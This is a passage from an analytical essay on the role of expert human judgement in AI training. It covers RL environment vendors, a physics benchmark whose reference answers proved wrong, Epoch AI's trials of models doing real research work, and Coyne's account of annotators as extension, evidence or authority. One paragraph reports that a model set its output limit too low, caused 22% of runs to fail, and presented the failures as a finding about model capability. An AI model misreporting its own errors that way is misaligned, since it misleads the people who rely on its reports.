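Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, takes a position between these two. In *Sweatshop data is over* (2025), its founders Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil agree that models should learn by attempting tasks and seeing the results. But they don't think models can yet learn by trial and error in the real world, so they argue that somebody has to build simulations, and that only people who know a job well can make them realistic.

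Besiroglu and colleagues' main example is an infrastructure engineer, who keeps large computer systems running. A simple test can check that a system works today, but an experienced engineer also knows that it should survive a failed component, a security attack and a sudden rise in traffic, and can build an environment that tests for all of these. Besiroglu and colleagues call such tacit knowledge the bottleneck to further progress. They predict that full-time specialists will replace contractors who label data, because each environment takes months of sustained attention.

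Training models in RL environments changes when experts give their judgement more than whether they give it. According to Mechanize, a training task consists of a prompt, the time and space to work on it, and a grader or rubric that scores the result. The reward comes from an outcome if the grader checks whether a simulated server stays up, but it is still what Silver and Sutton would call prejudgement if the grader applies a rubric to a legal argument. Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes a legal example in which lawyers from leading firms write up a scenario from a real case and outline the emails and files it would involve, and models help fill in the documents.

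More than a year later, the prediction about environments has held up well. Epoch AI includes Mercor and Surge, which used to deal mainly in human data, among the companies that now build environments. One founder told Epoch AI that it was hard to know how much customers use environments for reinforcement learning and how much to generate good examples for fine-tuning. If much of the use is for fine-tuning, the change from older datasets is smaller than it looks.

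The prediction about full-time specialists has been less accurate. Mercor's contractors were still working about 11 hours a week on average in August 2026, and Mercor was paying them more than ever. Mechanize's hiring also seems inconsistent with its emphasis on deep expertise. Its job advert *Junior Software Engineer* is open to people who are about to graduate or have up to two years' experience. This may be because software can test so much of an engineer's work automatically that even a junior programmer might build a good coding task. In law, by contrast, a junior would struggle to say what an experienced judge would find persuasive.

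Low-paid data work hasn't disappeared either. Perrigo (2025), in *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, agrees that the big money has moved to experts, but quotes the researcher Milagros Miceli, who says the traditional workforce is growing. Many of the people who used to label data or moderate content now check whether existing models are working properly. Experts seem to have joined these workers without replacing them.

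Besiroglu and colleagues also expect environments to stay valuable as models improve, much as a good game still interests skilled players. The comparison holds for chess against oneself, where the opponent improves too, but a fixed task, like a fixed rubric, stops being useful for training once the model always succeeds. Somebody then has to build harder tasks. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if customers expect to keep buying them, but the need for harder tasks doesn't depend on that interest. It is still unclear how soon models will be able to build those tasks themselves.

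### Judging work that is better than one's own

If experts can no longer give better answers than models, developers might still need them to check the models' answers. Ye and Benton's experiment doesn't test this, because its expert was more capable than the model it corrected. Two evaluations from autumn 2026 come closer to testing it, and their results seem at first to conflict.

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The problems extend known results with known methods. One, for example, adapts a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. Each problem has a definite answer that is hard to guess. When the answer was a formula, the team usually supplied values to plug in so that it could be checked as a number.

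OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 problems when it could search the web, at an average cost of under $3 a problem, and 46 when it couldn't. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 both with and without search. The team ran each test once, so the three-problem gap between the two models could be chance. Either score is still remarkable, because the problems span more fields than any one physicist has mastered.

Astra was right on several other problems that the team first thought it had got wrong. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Using the original answers as training rewards would have penalised the model for being right. If four of the 50 reference answers had been wrong, for example, a perfect model would have scored 92%, while one that matched all the experts' answers, including the wrong ones, would have scored 100%.

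The experts were still useful because they could use disagreements to decide which problems to recheck. Suppose a model gets 98% of problems right, an expert working alone gets 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 problems, the expert will be wrong and the model right on 98, and the model will be wrong and the expert right on 18. If the expert overruled the model every time they differed, accuracy would fall to 90%. But by rechecking both solutions each time, the expert could catch nearly all of the model's mistakes. The expert might miss the two problems that both got wrong, but only if their wrong answers matched.

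This kind of checking is expensive. At $85 an hour, Mercor's average rate in October 2025, a day's work costs $680. Having experts solve all 1,000 problems would cost about $38,000 for each model mistake they caught. That may be worth paying to catch a mistake in the design of a bridge or a drug, but not in most of what people ask a chatbot.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work that had no single right answer, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Any of this work would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it.

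Astra, which had corrected physicists, made an elementary mistake in one of these tasks. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had drawn a simple one. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement.

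Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. A developer therefore can't infer from high benchmark scores that a model's work no longer needs checking.

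The two evaluations are compatible because they tested different work. Chandra and colleagues began with a question that a physicist had already chosen and turned into a calculation, while Epoch AI's tasks included deciding what was worth showing or testing. Chandra and colleagues also see agents struggle with such decisions in physics. In their experience, agents that propose new problems dwell on details that people find uninteresting, and seldom switch to an easier question when the original proves too hard. They stress that these are impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

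The gap may not last. Hong and colleagues dropped one charting task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. As the easy faults disappear, the remaining ones will take more skill to find. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) still sees areas where the newest Claude falls well behind people, but says its weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are now harder to describe. Reviewers have to be able to describe a fault before they can put it in a rubric. Developers may then need fewer but much more skilled reviewers.

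### Decisions that people may want to keep

Coyne asks why a developer should listen to annotators at all, and distinguishes three roles they can have. Under *extension*, annotators apply the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time to consider. Under *evidence*, they tell the developer something it doesn't know, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they have some right to decide, even if the developer disagrees.

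Coyne doesn't ask whether an accurate prediction of people's judgements could replace the people, but the answer seems to depend on the role.

| Role | Coyne's example | Could prediction replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral | Yes, once the developer has made its views clear |
| Evidence about facts | Whether a dose of medicine is correct | Yes, where the predictions are reliable |
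| Evidence about a community's views | Whether repeating offensive words from popular songs is offensive | Yes, with new samples as views change |
| Authority | Whether to say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer | Not obviously |

InstructGPT's annotators clearly served as an extension of its developers' judgment. The developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. If the ideal annotator answers exactly as the developer would, a model that gives the same answers is just as good, and the developer can overrule either.

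When expert judgement is used as evidence, its value depends on how reliable it is. A good prediction of what 20 physicians would say about a dose is nearly as informative as asking them. If a model has become more accurate than the physicians, predicting their answers would even be worse than giving its own, as the faulty physics solutions show.

A developer would still need some people to check that the predictions were accurate. Confirming that a model agrees with physicians 95% of the time, to within two percentage points, takes about 460 new judgements on randomly chosen cases, whether the model makes ten thousand predictions or ten million. This work could therefore continue indefinitely without employing many people.

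Authority is different because it depends on who is judging. Even if an opinion poll might predict an election perfectly, most people would still want to hold the election. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a "mini-legislature", which can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the right answer. If a developer replaced the vote with a model's prediction of it, the people affected would lose their say, even if the result was the same.

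One reply is that people can delegate. Coyne describes a variant of Constitutional AI in which a representative group chooses the principles and a model applies them. The group exercises authority once, and the model then extends the group's views instead of the developer's. So even here, a model could decide most individual cases by predicting the group's judgment, provided that the group could review the results and change its mind.

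This gives little reason to keep using experts, however, because hired experts are not representatives. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no authority over anyone, but a group can acquire some if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by them. LAMP's 18 writers all had or were studying for the same degree, and nobody chose them to speak for readers. Knowing what a drug does doesn't give a physician the right to decide how much risk patients should accept.

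Native speakers come closer to having this authority, since a language belongs in some sense to the people who speak it. But Meta's team screened MENLO's annotators with a test and gave them feedback from trained experts. Those are sensible ways to collect reliable evidence, but Coyne argues that choosing annotators for their agreement with the developer, or training them towards it, removes the independence that authority requires. If a developer did this and then claimed that the public had shaped its model, it would be passing off its own decisions as someone else's, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

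Suppose a developer has to decide whether its chatbot should address strangers in French as *tu* or the more formal *vous*. A linguist can explain what each conveys, and a survey, or a model that predicts survey results, can estimate which most people would prefer, but neither establishes who should choose. Coyne would probably leave the choice to the developer, on the grounds that style has no correct answer and a company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. That view is reasonable when the chatbot is one product among many, but it becomes harder to defend as chatbots write more of the French that people read.
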